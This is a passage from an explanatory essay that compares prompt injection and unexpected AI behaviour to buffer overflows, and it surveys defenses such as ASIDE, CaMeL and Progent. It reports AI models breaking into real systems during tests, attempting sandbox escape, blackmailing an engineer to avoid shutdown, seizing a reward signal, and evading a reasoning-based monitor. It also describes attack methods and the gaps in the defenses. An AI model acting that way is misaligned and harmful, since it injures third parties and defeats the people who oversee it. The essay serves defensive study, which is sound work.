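Newer models are harder to inject, but how much harder depends on the number of attempts. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, which Narisetty and colleagues cite, an adaptive attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, an attacker with a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The measured rate is lower, which suggests that some targets are much harder than others. Even so, retrying helps an attacker against the model,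 whereas a correct bounds check blocks the overflow it guards against however many times an attacker tries.

Safeguards around a model can block most of the prompt injections that would otherwise succeed. In Anthropic's May 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, attacks succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without additional safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. The rate without safeguards was 50.7% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. With Opus 4.8's extended reasoning turned off, the safeguards stopped every attack in all 129 test environments. Even at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who targeted 10,000 agents with the same injection could expect to succeed against about 50.

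In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes more mixed results for OpenAI's model. Attacks typed directly into a chat rarely worked, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. Both companies have since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully ‘solved’" (quoted in Narisetty and colleagues), and the NCSC also expects that developers can only reduce the risk.

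### Marking data inside the model

Memory errors in Android declined after programmers began writing new code in a different language. Two kinds of redesign are meant to do something similar for language models. One changes the model itself so that it can distinguish data from instructions.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) does this by rotating the embeddings of data. The software splits the list of numbers for each data token into pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). It leaves instruction tokens unchanged. The software chooses which tokens to rotate based on where the text came from, so an attacker can't undo the rotation through the wording of an email. Zverev and colleagues then trained six existing models on about 52,000 examples of instructions and data, none of them attacks.

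The average attack success rate across the models fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test of instructions hidden in text, and from 45% to 36% on another. The comparison models were a reasonable baseline because they already had special markers around the data and a prompt explaining them. Usefulness stayed about the same on most measures. The benefit varied a good deal between models. On one test, the success rate fell from 33.4% to 9.6% against Mistral 7B, but only from 44.3% to 43.7% against Llama 2 7B.

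Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as the kind of separation their theorem calls for. But its results suggest that making the source of a text identifiable solves only part of the problem, because the model must also learn to act on that information consistently. In the ASIDE version of Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could tell data from instructions with 100% accuracy from the first layer, so the error rate P was effectively zero on those test prompts. The same model still followed hidden instructions in 41.3% of cases on one test, compared with 43.3% without the rotation.

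The rotation does make the model less likely to obey injected text. When Zverev and colleagues gave that text the embeddings of instructions instead of data, the model obeyed it almost twice as often. Their attack tests used standard benchmarks and single exchanges, so the results do not show how well ASIDE would resist attackers like those in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The method also requires the developer to know in advance which text is data. An email program can treat every incoming message as data, but a general assistant may receive a pasted document and a request in the same message.

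### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

The other redesign leaves the model unchanged and relies on an out-of-model defense, ordinary software that limits what the model can do, regardless of what text it has read. The best-known example is CaMeL, from Google DeepMind. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two language models, one that plans and acts and another that handles untrusted text.

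Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a report to the address given in the latest email. A simplified version of CaMeL's plan would look like this:

```
email   = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Which address is given?", email)
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

1. The planning model receives the user's request and writes the plan in a restricted form of Python. It does not see the email.
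2. An ordinary program called the interpreter runs the first line and fetches the email, which it tags as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. It has no access to tools.
4. The interpreter stores the address with a tag that records where it came from. Tags can also record who may read a value.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy, such as a rule that only certain people may receive the report. If the address fails the check, the interpreter can block the message or ask the user, as TechSpot describes.

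Suppose the email contains a hidden order to forward the user's other messages. The planning model never receives the order, and the plan has no line that forwards messages. The order may corrupt the quarantined model's output, but the worst result is a false address. A parameterized query separates instructions from data in the same way.

A false address can still do harm because the plan takes the address from the data. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) likewise explains that separating the two models protects the sequence of actions, but protecting the data also requires policies. If the policy in this example allowed reports to go to any address, the attacker would receive the report.

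Where a policy does apply, it works for every phrasing, because the interpreter checks where a value came from, not how it is worded. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for a simplified programming language. Changing data that a program labels as untrusted cannot change any value that the program recognizes as trusted. In the paper's version of the email task, the recipient's address stays untrusted after the quarantined model has extracted it. This guarantee is much closer to a bounds check than anything a model learns from examples.

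A real interpreter can fail to provide what the proof guarantees. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how CaMeL's interpreter can miss indirect influence. For example, a plan might set a message's priority to "normal" and change it to "high" if an email says it is urgent. If the email doesn't say so, the priority stays "normal" and keeps its trusted tag, even though an outsider's text determined the result. Untrusted text can also determine which branch a program takes among those the planning model wrote in advance. This limits the text's influence to the options in the plan, but one of them may suit the attacker.

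According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection covered by its threat model succeeded. It used almost three times as many tokens. The threat model excludes attacks that only affect what the user reads, such as a document that produces a misleading summary.

Some tasks don't fit the design. If a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email, the steps are in the untrusted text, and the planning model cannot plan them without reading it. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who accept this kind of loss and say their designs prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". Unlike programmers who moved from C to Rust, who could still write a phone's operating system, users who move to a restricted agent may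 lose some of the jobs they wanted an agent for. Developers can recover some of these jobs by asking the user to approve each sensitive action, though Narisetty and colleagues warn that people tire of such requests and that attackers can target the user's judgment instead.

### An adaptive test of an out-of-model defense

Narisetty and colleagues point out that most evaluations of out-of-model defenses had used fixed attacks, the same method that had made in-model defenses look strong. In June 2026 they tested Progent, an out-of-model defense that checks every tool call against a set of rules. A language model writes the rules and can revise them as the agent works, so they used an adaptive attack to try to get that model to permit a harmful action.

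In three runs on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, Progent reduced average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. One of the three groups of tasks had no successful attacks even without a defense, so the comparison depends on the other two. The adaptive attack succeeded slightly more often than the standard one on banking tasks (3.7% against 1.9%) and less often on tasks in the messaging service Slack (4.2% against 10.8%).

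Usefulness fell much more than it had with CaMeL. Under attack, the agent completed 45.2% of its tasks without Progent and 27.1% with it. With Progent under the adaptive attack, it completed 25.8%. Progent also needed about fifteen times as many model calls per task. The agent did as well as before on banking tasks under the standard attack, but completed fewer than half as many Slack tasks.

The result is encouraging, but the attack was much weaker than those in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company develops security tools for agents, wrote a single attack template by hand and did not use automated search to improve it. They suspect that the wording meant to influence the rule-writing model also made the injected instruction less effective on the agent. They have not yet tried an attack that uses only actions the rules already allow, which would not need to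 influence the rule-writing model.

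## Unexpected AI behavior when no one is attacking

Some writers see flaws like the buffer overflow as examples of a wider problem. A C programmer who sets aside 16 bytes for a name has not decided what should happen if a longer one arrives, but the program will still do something with it. Similarly, the designers of an AI system test it on some inputs and can only hope it behaves well on the rest. These writers argue that designers should expect surprises on the untested inputs, even when no one is trying to cause them, and that fixing each surprise as it appears will not prevent the next one.

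### The security mindset

In *AI safety mindset*, a wiki page last updated in 2017, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people who build advanced AI should think like computer security specialists. One of his examples is OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security. Its developers treat any bug that crashes the system as a security flaw, however strange the conditions that trigger it. A crash shows that the code can behave in ways its programmers did not intend, and an attacker may be able to turn the crash into something worse, as in Aleph One's example.

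Yudkowsky's other example has no attacker. If NASA's engineers learned that a space probe's software would crash when seven planets lined up, he writes, they would fix the bug even if they expected no such alignment during the mission. In his view, an odd special case matters because it shows that the underlying design is wrong, and the same fault may appear in cases nobody has imagined. He accepts that this standard would be excessive for a word processor, but it suits systems that have to work the first time.

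elspood (2022), in *Security Mindset*, draws on two decades of work in computer security. One organization's website had a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker submit text that other visitors' browsers then run as a program. elspood reported the flaw in every annual test, and each time the organization wrote a more complicated filter to catch the attack in the latest report. The next test got past the filter. The proper fix was to encode the text when the site displayed it, so that browsers would show it and not run it.

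Buffer overflows disappeared from web applications once developers lost direct access to the functions that manage memory, as they do in a memory-safe language. elspood found ways to make the whole class of flaw impossible for about 80% of web vulnerabilities, but doubts that most AI researchers could work under such restrictions. elspood also recommends keeping lists of known failures, although they are useless as a defense. The software industry needed many failed fixes for cross-site scripting before it understood the right one, so a temporary patch may still help somebody find a lasting fix.

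Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI with computer security again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports their argument that safeguards on a superhuman AI would have to hold in every odd case an intelligent opponent might exploit, and that the opponent could be the AI itself. Kraus finds historical analogies informative but warns that they can mislead, especially about a technology with no clear precedent.

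Williams-King and colleagues use memory corruption as a parallel to prompt injection only. They compare reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted, to internet routing. Network operators tell each other which addresses they can reach, and traffic follows the routes that look best. An operator can therefore attract other people's traffic by announcing a good route that does not exist. The problem comes from the operator's incentives and can occur even when every message is correctly formatted.

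### Accidents and searches

OpenBSD's rule and elspood's website both involve an attacker trying to get in. Without an attacker, an AI system might never receive the inputs that would break it.

Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a program takes one kilobyte of input, or 8,000 bits. There are 2^8000 possible inputs, roughly 10^2400. Suppose also that 10^100 of them make the program misbehave. The chance that a random input is one of these is

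10^100 / 10^2400 = 10^−2300

A program that received a billion random inputs every second would not misbehave before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program may find a bad input in an afternoon.

This seems to concede the objection, but the dialogue goes on: "What matters isn’t so much the “adversary” part as the optimization part." Anything that searches hard for a particular result can reach states that chance would never reach, and an AI pursuing a goal is doing this kind of search. Yudkowsky's central example on the wiki page is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter designed to maximize a reward signal. Hutter imagined that people would control the signal and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the signal. AIXI would do this by following its design as written, without anyone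 tampering with it.

The calculation also assumes that bad inputs are extremely rare and that ordinary inputs are random, but neither has to be true. A 16-byte buffer for names overflows when someone enters a long name. Testers usually find such common failures early, so the remaining failures occur under conditions they never tried. Those conditions can become common when people start using the system for something new.

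How much the objection matters therefore depends on what the AI is doing. A model that answers one question has little opportunity to search, but an agent that works toward a goal for many hours and tries something else whenever it fails can examine many possibilities, including some its developers would have ruled out if they had thought of them.

### Whether neural networks are more forgiving

Critics of the security mindset argue that neural networks are much less fragile than programs or rockets. Engineers can double a model's size or training data, or swap some of its parts, and it usually still works, whereas a rocket with fuel tanks twice the intended size would explode. Defenders usually answer that this shows only that a model's abilities are robust. If engineers doubled the thrust in a rocket's maneuvers, the engines might work perfectly and the rocket would still miss the moon.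 A model could likewise remain skilled while doing something its developers did not want.

The critics are right that a model can tolerate many errors that would stop a program. One wrong byte in a return address can crash a program, while a misspelled word rarely changes a model's answer much. But a model that tolerates random errors may still fail on inputs selected by a search, as Zou and colleagues showed with meaningless strings. Tolerance can also hide a failure. OpenBSD's developers know when to apply their rule because a program that crashes stops at once. A model that has gone wrong can keep producing competent work, without anything like a crash to alert people.

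### The cybersecurity tests of 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations during tests, without anyone attacking the models. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. The models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the exercises, although the prompts said they had none. The first three incidents came to light in July 2026, and in September Anthropic added a fourth and a much longer analysis. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

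Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that most concerned Anthropic. A document in the exercise indicated that an employee of the fictional company would install a certain Python package. No package of that name existed on PyPI, the public site that most Python software comes from, so the model set out to publish a malicious one there. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. It looked without success for cryptocurrency to pay for a number, and eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new software. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the live database of the company that owned the system.

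Early in the run, the model wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet" and that publishing the package there would be a real and unacceptable attack. It then decided it was probably in a simulation and continued.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had received false information about their surroundings. It withdrew much of that excuse in its September analysis. Anthropic showed the results of Mythos 5's actions one at a time to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of them came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted only about 1% as real. Anthropic also replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real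 rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of them, about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the site was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

The prompt was still part of the problem because it did not specify which systems the model could attack. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the most recent input. It stopped 40% of the time if it had taken three turns since the reminder.

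Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target. From outside, this looked much like the Mythos 5 incident, but the model went wrong in a different way. It acknowledged in its written reasoning that the website was real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise. In replays from the original transcript, it acted against the company 69% of the time. Evidence that the business was real barely changed that rate (67%). A notice forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were harmless reading of pages or data. Teaching models to recognize the real internet would therefore not have prevented this incident.

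Anthropic's pre-release tests had never combined mixed signs about whether the setting was real or simulated with an exercise that had no intended solution within its scope. To that extent, the incidents fit the lesson from overflows. But Anthropic had already reported milder cases of both biased reasoning and recklessness in its models, much as experienced C programmers knew about `gets` before the 1988 worm. Anthropic had not foreseen the situation in which these weaknesses would do this much harm.

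Anthropic suspects that training contributed. Many of its training environments are simulations, so a model in training is usually right to conclude that it is in one, and it may learn to assume this whenever it is uncertain. In some flawed training tasks, Mythos 5 had already justified reckless or dishonest actions by reasoning that it was in a simulation. Those actions harmed nobody because the websites were imitations.

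The incidents also show that rare conditions can arise without anyone looking for them. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model broke into outside systems, about one in 23,500. The implications for everyday use are unclear because the exercises told the models to attack something and ran without the safeguards that come with released models. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely when nobody asks for a cyberattack. But Mythos 5 tried to get out of its restricted environment in 59% of runs on simulated coding tasks outside cybersecurity that it could not complete without crossing a boundary.

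Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise, but still did poorly. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures probably overstate the danger, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior. The two newer models also took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

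Anthropic believes that cutting the test machines off from the internet, as intended, would have prevented all four incidents. This out-of-model defense would have worked regardless of the models' reasoning about their surroundings. A monitor that depended on another model did worse, flagging only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat nothing as real. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

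### Training on examples and training on reasons

Anthropic has since added exercises like these to its tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had already used an earlier failure to study whether training on such cases helps in other situations. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, because nearly all of it had consisted of conversations, while the scenarios gave the model tools and let it act on its own.

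They first tried something close to a patch. They generated thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test, kept the responses in which the model behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They then produced a second set of responses to similar dilemmas, in which the model also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well. In a third set, the user, not the AI, faced the ethical problem and asked for advice, and the model gave a careful answer based on Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave. The table shows how often the model misbehaved after training, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

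| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice data worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas like those in the test, and used about one twenty-eighth of the text. On a separate automated audit covering a wider range of behavior, the model trained on advice had the best overall score, while training on the dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior. Kutasov and colleagues warn that the narrower training can make matters worse in one respect, because developers lose a test that would have revealed the problem, while most of the problem remains.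 They still consider direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as susceptibility to a particular jailbreak.

The title credits the improvement to reasons, but the experiment does not fully isolate their effect because the instructions that produced the better responses also asked for openness and respect for rules. The quality of the answers clearly mattered too, since misbehavior on the test rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out the final step, in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely. The separate audit also covers a finite set of situations, and they do not rule out harmful behavior in situations that neither test covers.

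A later model, Mythos 5, provides some evidence. Anthropic had prepared training tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded the model only for accepting this. It left them out of the final model's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now calls leaving them out a mistake. It later took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it on a broader set of such tasks. In simulated scenarios, the copy averaged about 2.8 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (least) to 10 (most), compared with about 4.1 for the final Mythos 5. The training reduced biased reasoning, which Anthropic had not been tracking closely at the time, but did not eliminate it.

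A fix for a known failure can also work beyond the examples that prompted it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods for ten known failures, including deception and flattery, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is a better result than Kutasov and colleagues got from training on similar dilemmas. But the agents started with failures that researchers had already named and could measure, which designers don't have when a system surprises them.

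Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* why such surprises may become harder to investigate. His team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside models, now puts more effort into finding the causes of unwanted behavior and anticipating how training will affect alignment. This is partly out of concern that people will catch fewer problems by reading what models write, because models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic's investigation of the 2026 incidents relied mainly on reading what the models had written, so a similar failure in a newer model could be harder to explain.
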